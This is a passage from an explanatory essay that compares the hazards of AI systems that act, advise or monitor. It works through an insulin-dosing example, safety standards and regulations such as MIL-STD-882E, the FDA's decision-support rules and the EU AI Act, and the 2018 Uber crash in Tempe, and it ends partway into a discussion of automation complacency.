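# Does an AI system's hazard depend on whether it acts, advises or monitors?

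## Hazard, and the three roles an AI system can have

An AI model can do harm only through whatever people have connected it to. Some models control equipment directly, such as software that steers a car or a coding agent that runs commands on a company's servers. Others make recommendations to a person, who then decides. Others monitor a process or somebody else's decisions, and flag or block what looks wrong. The same model can often do any of these jobs, and whoever installs it has to pick one.

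System safety engineering, the study of how complicated systems hurt people and how to prevent it, provides the methods for working out how dangerous each role is. It developed around aircraft, weapons and chemical plants, and its terms have stricter meanings than they do in everyday speech.

### What counts as a hazard

When a deep fryer's thermostat sticks, the element keeps heating and the oil can get hot enough to catch fire. The stuck thermostat is a *failure*, meaning that a part has stopped doing its job. The overheated oil is the *hazard*. Any injury to the cook or damage to the kitchen is the *harm*, and *severity* is how bad that harm is, from a blister to a death. A *safeguard* is anything that keeps a failure from producing the hazard, or the hazard from producing harm. A fuse that cuts the current and a smoke alarm are both safeguards.

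People often use the word "hazard" loosely. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, defines it as a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. One of its examples is a chemical plant that releases toxic material. The release is a hazard even if the wind blows away from the town and nobody gets hurt. Distinguishing hazard from harm is useful because engineers can do a lot about the release but nothing about the wind. A slightly weaker definition is that a hazard is a system state that leads to harm in some foreseeable circumstances.

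Under this definition, a broken part can cause a hazard but is never a hazard itself. Leveson and Thomas list "brake failure" as a common mistake in naming hazards; the hazard is a vehicle too close to an obstacle. A system can also reach a hazardous state with nothing broken, as when a crew flies a sound aircraft into a hillside. A wrong answer from an AI model is therefore also a possible cause, and whether it produces a hazard depends on what happens to the answer next.

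The US military's safety standard, which SEBoK's *System Safety* quotes, also treats a hazard as a condition that could lead to an accident. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019) instead defines a hazard as any "potential source of harm" and uses a separate term, hazardous situation, for when people are exposed to it. Under that definition, insulin itself could count as a hazard, whether in the vial or in the patient, and the software's role would not change that. Defining a hazard as a condition therefore suits the present question better. ISO's definition of *risk* as the probability of harm combined with its severity is still useful. Calling one role more hazardous than another means that wrong outputs lead to harm more often in that role, or to worse harm.

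### One dosing model, three connections

Insulin lowers blood glucose. Many hospital patients with diabetes need it, and the right dose changes with meals, illness and other drugs. Too little leaves glucose high, while too much can cause confusion, seizures and, at worst, death. Doctors grade low glucose by severity. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) counted a reading under 54 milligrams per decilitre as clinically significant, and one under 40, or any episode in which the patient needed another person's help, as severe.

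In Leveson and Thomas's template, a hazard description includes the system, the unsafe condition and the loss it can lead to. Here the hazard is "the infusion system delivers more insulin than the patient needs, which can injure or kill". The safety requirement is that the system must not deliver more insulin than the patient needs, however the hospital sets it up.

A model might take a patient's glucose, weight, meals and recent doses and output the next insulin dose in units. The hospital can send that number straight to the pump, which delivers the dose. It can instead show the number on a screen, where a nurse reads it and programs the pump. Or the nurse can enter a dose first, and software can compare it with the model's number and raise an alert if the two differ by more than a tolerance someone has chosen. The model is identical in all three arrangements, with the same training, inputs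 and mistakes.

One question separates the roles: what must still happen between the model's output and its effect on the world?

- For an *AI that acts*, no person has to decide anything. The output takes effect.
- For an *AI that advises*, a person has to adopt the output.
- For an *AI that monitors*, somebody or something else must already be doing the job. The output can only interrupt that work or let it stand.

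Suppose the right dose is 4 units and the model computes 14. If the model acts, the patient gets 14. If it advises, the patient gets 14 only if the nurse enters 14. If it monitors and the nurse correctly enters 4, an alert sounds even though the dose is right (a *false alarm*), which could lead the nurse to change it. If the nurse enters 14 by mistake, the two numbers match, so no alert sounds (a *miss*) and the patient gets the overdose.

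Hospital wards have examples of all three roles. An example of acting is automated insulin delivery, in which an algorithm links a glucose sensor to a pump. *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* (Olsen, Spanakis and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that adjust delivery continuously and typically need no outside change except for doses at meals, though few hospitals have adopted them. In a pilot with 18 patients on ordinary wards, *Automated Insulin Delivery with Remote Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Hospitalized Patients*, such a system ran in automated mode for a median of 95% of the time.

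In a trial at three Chinese hospitals, Ying and colleagues tested their software in an advisory role. It calculated insulin doses for the next 24 hours, and physicians (not nurses, as in the example) reviewed and confirmed the doses on the morning round.

The closest match for monitoring is the smart infusion pump, which checks what a nurse has programmed against the limits in a stored drug library. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed 13.7 million infusions of all kinds from 90 institutions. The limits are preset numbers rather than the output of a trained model, so the pump has a similar place in the process to the system in the example but works differently.

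The phrase "AI-assisted" hides these differences. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* uses the term for both decision support and closed-loop control, and cautions that it covers diverse approaches rather than a single technology.

### The four stages of a task

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed an older scheme in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Sheridan and Verplank had earlier ranked automation on a single scale of ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. The 2000 paper instead splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage heavily or lightly, independently of the others. Parasuraman and his colleagues thought it mattered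 which stages a machine takes over, because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

| Stage | Model sets the pump | Model recommends a dose | Model checks the nurse's dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Model | Model, and the nurse as far as she looks | Nurse; the model separately |
| Analysing it | Model | Mostly the model | Nurse; the model separately |
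| Choosing | Model | Model proposes, nurse settles | Nurse; the model then objects or doesn't |
| Carrying out | Pump, on the model's command | Pump, as the nurse programs it | Pump, as the nurse programs it, unless the check blocks it |

The model does much the same work in acting and advising until the third stage. At that stage, a person makes the choice if the model is advising, but not if it is acting.

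Monitoring fits the scheme less neatly, because the four stages describe doing a single task, and a monitor checks someone else's task. It takes in the nurse's entry, analyses it, decides whether to object, and then objects or stays silent. A monitor can be fully automatic at all four stages of its own small task, so it isn't simply a model with less automation than an adviser.

The scheme also has critics. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to their fellow researcher Kaber, agree with him that models of this kind may not describe what operators of complex systems do, and that the models' predictions differ from real-life observations. That is a good reason to use the four stages to describe who does what, and to look elsewhere for evidence about which arrangement is safer.

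### Cases on the border

Automatic emergency braking watches the road and the driver's response to it, and brakes if a crash is imminent. Huang, Lo and colleagues (2025) call this role the Guardian in *Toward AI Standardization*. A Guardian runs in the background and takes full control only in an emergency, overriding the driver if necessary. The system acts, because nobody makes a decision between its output and the brakes. It also monitors, because it watches another decision-maker, the driver, for errors.

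A monitor that blocks by itself, instead of only raising an alert, is a *filter*, and every filter both monitors and acts. When an email spam filter misses, some junk reaches the inbox. When it raises a false alarm, a job offer goes to a folder that the recipient never opens, and no person chose to put it there. A false alarm from a plain alert takes a moment of somebody's attention, but a filter acts on the false alarm, for example by braking a car hard on a clear motorway with a lorry behind it. In the insulin example, a filter using the mistaken figure of 14 would refuse the nurse's correct 4, and the patient would go without insulin until somebody sorted it out.

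A single device can have two roles. The infusion pumps that Souza and colleagues studied act as a filter at their hard limits, which a nurse can't override. She has to reprogram the infusion or leave the drug library. The pumps also have soft limits, which only warn and leave the decision to her. Clinicians overrode 92.9% of the soft-limit alerts, but the data, from 2014 to 2020, can't show how many of those overrides were sensible. Souza and colleagues work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

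In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009), Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues go further and treat alerting tools in general, from spell-checkers to collision warnings, as a source of non-binding advice. This view has some merit, since an alert does nothing until somebody responds. But a monitor differs from other advisers because people also draw conclusions from its silence. If a nurse's screen shows no recommended dose, she knows she has to work it out herself, but if she hears no alarm, she may assume the dose is fine.

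A triage list is harder to classify. Suppose a model ranks the patients in an emergency department by urgency and a nurse calls them in. The model nominally advises, because the nurse can call anyone she likes. But if she always calls whoever is at the top, the patient in nineteenth place waits three hours without any person having decided that they should, and for that patient the model acts. If she first reads the whole list and moves patients where the order looks wrong, the model advises. The software and the screen are the same in both cases, so the model's role depends on how the nurse uses the list, which has to be observed and can't be inferred from the hospital's label for the tool.

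Counting how often people accept the advice also doesn't show whether they check it. Physicians in the trial by Ying and colleagues adopted 752 of 760 recommendations. Perhaps they accepted them without checking, or perhaps they could see that the doses were good. Only their response to a bad recommendation would show which.

A system that alerts a person and leaves them two seconds to respond is formally a monitor. Huang and colleagues divide a driver's takeover from an automated car into perceiving the signal, making sense of the situation, and carrying out a manoeuvre. If these steps together take longer than two seconds, the alert is useless. Leveson and Thomas mention that this sort of flaw, in which feedback goes to someone who can't act on it, can become obvious as soon as somebody draws a diagram of who controls what.

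A person may be able to respond in time only by obeying at once. Aviation has deliberately adopted something close to this. Alberdi and colleagues note that pilots have strict instructions to treat every message from the Traffic Collision Avoidance System, which warns of nearby aircraft, as genuine and to respond immediately. The pilot still moves the controls, but the system has mostly made the choice. By the test above, such a system is much closer to acting than it appears, because a person only counts as deciding if they had enough time and information to decide otherwise.

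### The usual ranking

Most people who compare the roles rank monitoring as the least hazardous, advising next and acting as the most hazardous. Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, gives a table of relative risks that follows this order. Tools that annotate X-rays or raise alerts are rated "very low", and tools that recommend a treatment for the dentist to approve are rated "low-moderate". Systems that carry out tasks themselves are rated from "moderate" to "very high". Shujaat places the turning point where a system stops informing the clinician and starts acting on the clinical environment. The framework is conceptual and nobody has validated it. Shujaat also warns against reading its levels as a strict linear progression, since risk depends on factors such as whether a procedure can be undone. Safety standards and laws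 also often grade software partly by its role.

The hazard ought to be greatest for AI that acts, smaller for AI that advises, and smallest for AI that monitors, because each step seems to add one more thing that must fail before anyone gets hurt. When a model acts, a wrong output can affect the patient without any person's decision in between. When it advises, a person must also make a mistake. When it monitors, somebody else must make a mistake before the model's own mistake matters much.

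## How safety standards and laws grade software by its role

Standards bodies and legislators have tried to turn the usual ranking of roles into rules for how much testing software needs before people depend on it. They generally require more of software that acts, but none of the main schemes grades software by role alone. The grade also depends on how bad the harm could be, and often on whether a person would have time to step in. As a result, some schemes put an alarm on the same level as an automatic controller.

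### The US military's control categories

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* is the safety standard for American military equipment, including its software. Engineers rate a hardware hazard by its severity and probability, and they can often estimate the probability from how often similar parts have failed. Estimating it is harder for software because one program is rarely much like another, and the department holds that past data can't supply a failure probability for a single software function. Its engineers therefore grade software by severity and, in place of probability, by how much control the software has over the hardware.

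The standard has five categories of control:

| Category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no possibility for anyone or anything to detect a fault and step in before an accident |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but independent safeguards have time to step in; *or* displays information on which an operator must act immediately |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that somebody or something else must complete, *or* supplies information for critical decisions, with redundant, independent safeguards for each hazard |
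| 4. Influential | Supplies information to an operator, who doesn't have to act on it to avoid an accident |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that matters for safety |

Category 2 covers semi-autonomous control, but it also includes displays that control nothing, if an operator has to respond to them at once and a fault or delay in the display would let an accident happen. For example, a boiler operator may have to shut off the burner when a screen shows high pressure. If the screen freezes at a normal reading, the operator leaves the burner on and the boiler can burst. If the boiler also has a mechanical relief valve and an independent burner cut-out, the same screen moves down to category 3, because those safeguards would prevent the accident even if the screen failed.

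Engineers then combine the category with the severity of the worst accident. *Catastrophic* accidents include any death, and *critical* ones include a permanent partial disability. A *marginal* accident costs somebody at least a day's work, and a *negligible* one costs less than that. (Each level also has thresholds for money and environmental damage.) The number in each cell is an index of how much checking the software needs, with 1 the most:

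| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they can also skip the design analysis. Software at index 4 needs only safety-specific testing, and software at index 5 needs no safety-specific analysis or testing.

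Where people could die, categories 1 and 2 have the same index, so a warning screen that an operator must obey at once needs as much checking as software that runs the equipment by itself. Because the index also depends on severity, software that only informs an operator about something that could kill gets index 3, the same as autonomous software that could at worst put somebody off work for a few days.

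The insulin model shows that, contrary to the usual ranking, a monitor may need more checking than an adviser. The catastrophic column applies because an overdose can kill. If the model sets the pump, it falls into category 1 or 2, both of which give index 1. If it recommends a dose that a nurse must program, and the ward has other independent safeguards against an overdose, it falls into category 3, with index 2. If it checks the nurse's dose, and its alert is the only thing that would stop an overdose, it arguably belongs in category 2, with index 1.

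The matrix sets how thoroughly engineers must look for faults. The department cautions that it is not an assessment of risk. If engineers skip the work required at index 1, they must record the software's contribution as a high risk, and the programme manager must either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting that risk.

The standard also ranks safeguards, and warning devices come fourth out of five. Removing the hazard comes first, then changing the design, then adding a device that interrupts the accident. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last. This low ranking for warnings is compatible with strict checking of warning software, since a weak safeguard still needs to work when it is the only one.

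Choosing a category takes judgement. Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, found little published guidance on how to do it and proposed some rules. Under these rules, an analyst assumes category 1 until the design justifies a less strict one. Software shared by several functions takes the strictest category among them, which would matter to a hospital that used one model in several roles. The paper also splits category 2 into 2a, for control, and 2b, for monitoring. In its account, wrong or late information from monitoring software can lead to an accident, although a person can still step in unprompted.

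Tran and colleagues also count a safeguard as independent only if it draws on different data, makes its own decisions and fails separately. A nurse who checks a recommended dose against the same faulty glucose reading the model used would not count as an independent safeguard.

The categories predate most of the AI that engineers might now apply them to. Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, traced their wording to a 2010 military handbook. The department amended the standard in September 2023, and DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had since found 62 gaps in it, which could lead to a new revision. The amendment kept the five categories. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI 91-202 AFMCSUP AEDCSUP*, a local supplement to the amended standard, still refers to categories 1 through 5.

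### The medical regulators' grid

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, has a similar grid for software that serves a medical purpose but is not part of a hardware device. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) sorts this software by how seriously ill the patient is and by what the output is for.

- *Treat or diagnose* means that the output leads to immediate or near-term action. The software might deliver therapy through a connected device, or detect a disease.
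- *Drive clinical management* means that the output guides the next test or treatment, for example by triaging patients or picking up early signs of illness.
- *Inform clinical management* means that the output sets out options or gathers information, without triggering any action soon.

The US Food and Drug Administration's web page *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* shows the full grid. Category IV has the highest impact on patients and category I the lowest.

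| Patient's condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive | Inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Within any row, software that treats ranks above software that informs, but this order does not always hold across rows. Software that informs the care of a critically ill patient is in category II, the same category as software that treats a minor complaint. Software that drives a critically ill patient's care is in category III, one category higher than both.

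The columns only partly match acting, advising and monitoring. A program that diagnoses a stroke and reports it to a doctor is giving advice, but it is in the same column as treatment. A sepsis monitor could go in either of two columns, because detecting a disease counts as diagnosing it, while identifying early signs counts as driving care. For a critical condition, the diagnosis column is graded IV and the driving-care column III. The 2014 document also excludes the clearest case of acting, which is software whose purpose is to drive a hardware medical device, such as an insulin pump.

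The regulators knew that their categories left out things that can raise or lower the danger to patients. Their list of these includes how much the user relies on the output and whether the user could spot an error in it, which both directly affect whether a person's review protects anyone. But the category depends only on what the output is for and how ill the patient is, and the regulators left manufacturers to consider everything else separately. They also stressed that the grid was not a regulatory classification.

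In January 2025 the forum supplemented the 2014 grid with IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025). The new document also covers software inside hardware devices and mentions varying degrees of autonomy as a source of risk. It treats otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their intended contexts of use differ. The dosing model wired to a pump and the same model on a nurse's screen would therefore need separate risk descriptions, though the document provides no new grid for classifying them.

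### Which decision support escapes US device regulation

American developers of hospital software often want to know whether they are making a medical device at all. In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. To qualify, a product must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace or continuous glucose readings.
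2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single lab result.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely primarily on it.

The exemption is for recommendations, so an AI that acts can't qualify, though one that advises or monitors sometimes can. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is nonbinding guidance, explains how the agency applies the criteria.

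The FDA doesn't accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the output. It also cites *automation bias*, the tendency to give an automated aid's output more weight than the other evidence warrants, which it expects to be worse when a decision is urgent. The bias can lead a person to follow wrong automated advice (an *error of commission*) or to fail to act because the aid gave no prompt (an *error of omission*).

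Several of its examples come in near-pairs, where a small change of purpose brings the software under regulation:

| FDA doesn't intend to regulate as a device | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
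| Warns a prescriber that two drugs interact | Raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke |
| Flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug | Checks continuous glucose readings every 30 minutes for low blood sugar |

(The examples on the left assume that the product meets the remaining criteria.)

The first two rows are about advice and the last two about monitoring, and each role includes both software that is a device and software that isn't. A doctor can check the potassium warning against the lab result before signing the prescription, but has much less opportunity to check a sepsis alarm. The glucose example also fails on its input, because repeated sensor readings count as a pattern. The insulin model would therefore be a device in all three roles if it used a continuous glucose monitor.

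Lawyers disagreed about what the FDA's revised guidance of 6 January 2026 had changed. The 2022 version had treated time-critical software as failing the third criterion. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* interpreted the removal of that rule as a retreat that would let more software escape regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) instead pointed out that the limit on time-critical software had moved to the fourth criterion, leaving the overall approach the same. An article in the National Law Review noted that at least one passage in the revision still tied the limit to the third criterion, perhaps by oversight.

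The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January with a minor correction, deleting a reference to time-critical decisions so that the text matched the earlier revision. The limit under the fourth criterion remains, and software that fails any one of the four criteria is a device, so Covington's reading is right. The agency has never defined "time-critical", as Covington also noted, so developers have to work from examples like the 24-hour prediction.

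Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticizes the FDA's case for the rule, objecting that the agency still supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article, published by an aerospace institute, and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time. The second objection is weaker, because being used to urgent decisions doesn't give a doctor time to examine the basis for a recommendation.

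In the FDA's scheme, a person's review of software's advice counts only if the person could really carry it out, and having plenty of time isn't enough. In one FDA example, software suggests follow-up options after a routine mammogram. The decision isn't urgent, but the software is still a device because the doctor can't see which inputs it used or which of them mattered most.

### Aircraft and industrial plant

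The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by how much of a task it takes over. In the agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, Level 1 AI assists a person by gathering and analysing information or by supporting a choice of action. Level 2 AI works with a person in a team, and can carry out decisions and actions while the person directs or supervises it. Level 3 AI decides and acts by itself, with a person at most standing by as a safeguard. The scale resembles the four stages of a task that Parasuraman and his colleagues described.

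Like those stages, EASA's levels don't reflect how much people depend on a monitor. An AI that scans a runway for obstacles and warns the crew would sit at Level 1 however much the crew depended on it, because it gathers and analyses information. EASA deals with dependence separately. Engineers assess how severe the effects of a failure would be, and what they have to demonstrate depends on both the level and that severity.

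Industrial safety engineers start from a different question, which is whether the AI is part of the equipment that keeps a plant safe. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that two international standards bodies published in 2024, has these usage levels:

- **A1:** the AI is part of a safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically.
- **A2:** the AI is part of a safety-related system but can't make such decisions. It might run diagnostics, for example.
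- **B1 and B2:** engineers use the AI only while developing the safety-related system, with the same split over automatic decisions.
- **C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often a *demand* occurs. A demand is an occasion on which a protective function is needed.
- **D:** the AI is outside the safety function, and the design keeps it from having any effect on it.

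Suppose an AI controls the flow of chemicals into a reactor, and a conventional trip system shuts the reactor down if it gets too hot. The AI would be at level C, even though it acts on the plant all day, because its mistakes only make the trip system work more often. If a conventional controller ran the flow and an AI decided when to trip, the AI would be at A1, because it would be inside the function that everyone's safety depends on, though it may do nothing for months. Engineers would also give that function an integrity level, a target for how rarely it may fail. This grading is close to the reverse of the usual ranking, and it holds only because the plant has a trip system that doesn't share the controller's faults.

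TR 5469 is descriptive and imposes no requirements. ISO and IEC designed its successor, TS 22440, to set requirements, with separate parts for guidance and worked examples.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for *high-risk* AI systems, including a duty under Article 14 to design them so that people can oversee them. A system can become high-risk through product safety law or through a use listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring staff, assessing students or running critical infrastructure.

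Under product safety law, how software is graded depends largely on whether it counts as a "safety component". The 2024 definition covered any component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure or malfunction would endanger people or property. A monitor can qualify under either part of this definition. For critical infrastructure, the Act's introductory notes give the examples of systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in data centres. Neither runs the infrastructure, and the notes describe such components as protecting people and equipment without being necessary for the infrastructure to function.

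The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, narrowed the definition. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, features that merely assist users or optimise performance are no longer automatically high-risk, provided that their failure wouldn't be dangerous. Software that reduces a lift's energy use should therefore no longer be automatically high-risk, while software that detects a passenger between the closing doors still should be. The classification depends on the consequences of failure, and a monitor that fails to raise an alarm can be as dangerous as a faulty motor controller.

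According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments also moved the EU's machinery regulation to a part of the Act where fewer of its obligations apply, so industrial robots and similar machines will be regulated mainly under machinery law.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

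For the listed uses, role matters in a different way. Article 6(3), as adopted in 2024, exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it doesn't materially influence a decision. A system can qualify in any of four ways:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
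- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exemption is not available for systems that profile people.

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can fall outside the high-risk class because it checks decisions made by people. The Act's notes give the example of software that reviews a teacher's past grades and flags any that depart from the teacher's usual pattern. But AI that watches students for cheating during tests can be high-risk, because the Act's annex lists it, along with software that decides whom to admit. So the Act doesn't treat monitoring as generally more or less risky than deciding.

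The difference makes some sense. If the grade checker misses an unfair mark, the student has the same mark as before, and if it raises a false alarm, a teacher has time to look again. The exam monitor can start a cheating accusation against a student who did nothing wrong. A fire alarm that misses a fire is worse still, because people in the building may be relying on it to tell them when to leave. But legislators are assuming that a person will properly review what the grade checker flags, and the exemption is less justified if that review is poor.

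### Where the schemes conflict

None of the schemes grades software by role alone. All of them include severity, though EASA assesses it separately from its levels and the AI Act covers it mostly by listing products and uses. Only some include how much time people have to respond. The military standard classes software as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if someone has a chance to step in before an accident, and the FDA withholds its exemption when a doctor would be too rushed to check. The usage levels in TR 5469 include no test of time.

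A person with no time to respond is not a real safeguard, so a scheme that counts human review as a safeguard regardless of how long the review takes could put a dangerous system in a low category.

The schemes differ most in how they rank monitors. EASA's levels, like the dentistry framework that Shujaat proposed, measure how much of the work a machine takes over from a person. A monitor takes over very little, so it ranks low. The military categories, TR 5469 and the definition of a safety component depend more on what happens if the software fails. If people have no other protection, a monitor can rank as high under these schemes as anything else in the plant. An alarm for a failing engine could be at EASA's lowest AI level and still need the most thorough checking under the military standard.

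If a hazard is a system state that leads to harm, the second approach is more accurate because it traces a failure to its consequences. It is also harder to apply, because engineers need information that a label such as "decision support" doesn't provide: what other safeguards exist, whether those would fail at the same time, and whether people would notice trouble without the alarm.

The grades are experts' judgements about where to focus checking, not evidence that one role causes more harm than another. The Department of Defense graded software by its degree of control because it had no usable failure rates for software, and IMDRF left users' reliance out of its categories even though it recognised that reliance affects safety. Only observing people at work with these systems can show whether a nurse would catch a wrong dose, or miss one because no alarm sounded.

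## AI that acts: how an error takes effect without a person's decision

When an AI system acts, its output has to pass through other machinery before it can hurt anyone. In the insulin example, the model outputs the number 14. Software turns that into a command for the pump, which delivers 14 units under the patient's skin. The patient's glucose falls over the next hour or two, and if it falls far enough and nobody treats it, the patient is harmed.

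Something could stop the error at any of these steps. The pump might have an *interlock*, a simple, independent mechanism that prevents a dangerous action whatever the controller commands. This one would block every dose above 10 units. Later, a nurse might notice that the patient is sweating and confused, and give sugar. But nobody looks at the dose before the pump delivers it, so the hospital has to install protection in advance or rely on somebody to step in after the patient has received the insulin.

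An AI that acts can also do harm by failing to give a command. Leveson and Thomas's manual lists four types of unsafe command: a necessary command that is never given, a command that is dangerous in itself, one that comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and one that stops too soon or goes on too long. A car that doesn't brake for a pedestrian is an example of the first type, and a controller that keeps delivering insulin while glucose is already dropping is an example of the last.

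### Time to harm and time to step in

A person is a useful backup only if they can step in before the harm occurs. A hospital patient with a glucose sensor and a nurse nearby has a fair chance of being treated in time, because an insulin overdose takes a while to act. A car at 44 miles per hour covers about 20 metres every second, so if its driver needs three seconds to take over, the car travels about 60 metres before they do.

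In *Ironies of Automation*, an influential paper on industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that whether a person can be the backup depends on how quickly the process can fail. If operators can leave a process alone for several minutes while they work out what has gone wrong, they can shut it down by hand. If it can fail within a few seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concluded, they shouldn't build the process.

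The harm from an error depends on whether its effects can be undone as well as on how fast they occur, so a slow error could easily be worse than a fast one. If a coding agent deletes a folder before anyone can object, a company with last night's backup loses only a morning's work. A climate controller that lets the air in a museum dry out may take weeks to crack a painting, but no restorer can fully repair the damage. Weeks should be enough time to step in if someone is checking the humidity.

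An insulin overdose is partly reversible. Nobody can remove the insulin, but sugar counteracts it, so late treatment still works up to a point. Even when an error is fully reversible, someone has to discover it before they can reverse it, and the time this takes varies widely.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong.

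The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software classes her as a vehicle |
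| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classes her as a bicycle and predicts that it will stay out of the car's path |
| 1.5 | The class goes back to "other", now partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The class is "bicycle" again, fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible |
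| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The car first detected the pedestrian from more than 100 metres away. At its speed, it needed about 27 metres to stop with the hardest braking Uber allowed the software. It had enough time to stop, but the software used most of that time trying to classify her. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. Uber also hadn't designed the system to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

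The pedestrian was only about 22 metres away when the software registered an emergency. The software then did nothing for one second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the danger or the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her at the start of it.

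When the second was up, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit. Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's warning and emergency braking systems without fully replacing their functions.

Only the operator was left to prevent the crash. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards her phone, and she looked up about a second before impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

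The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and found that she would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe if she had been attentive. But it also called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. If such distraction is typical, a company can expect it, and the operator was a much weaker safeguard than Uber's design assumed. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing, possibly under the influence of drugs.

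After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the object was reclassified and could brake hard to reduce the force of a collision. Uber also left Volvo's emergency systems on.

### Why people supervise automation badly

Bainbridge had described the operator's problem 35 years earlier. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable at it, and then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. The person is left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones.

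Citing experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Skills also fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may be clumsy when taking the controls, and an emergency usually calls for more skill than normal operation.

A person who takes over from an automated system also needs to know what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't do that. The automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. For example, an autopilot might hold a plane level by applying more and more rudder.

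Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company installs a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than people, even an alert supervisor can't check those decisions in real time. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's studies. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested part of that argument directly in a 1993 article. They had 40 people use a simple flight simulator over four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The software missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

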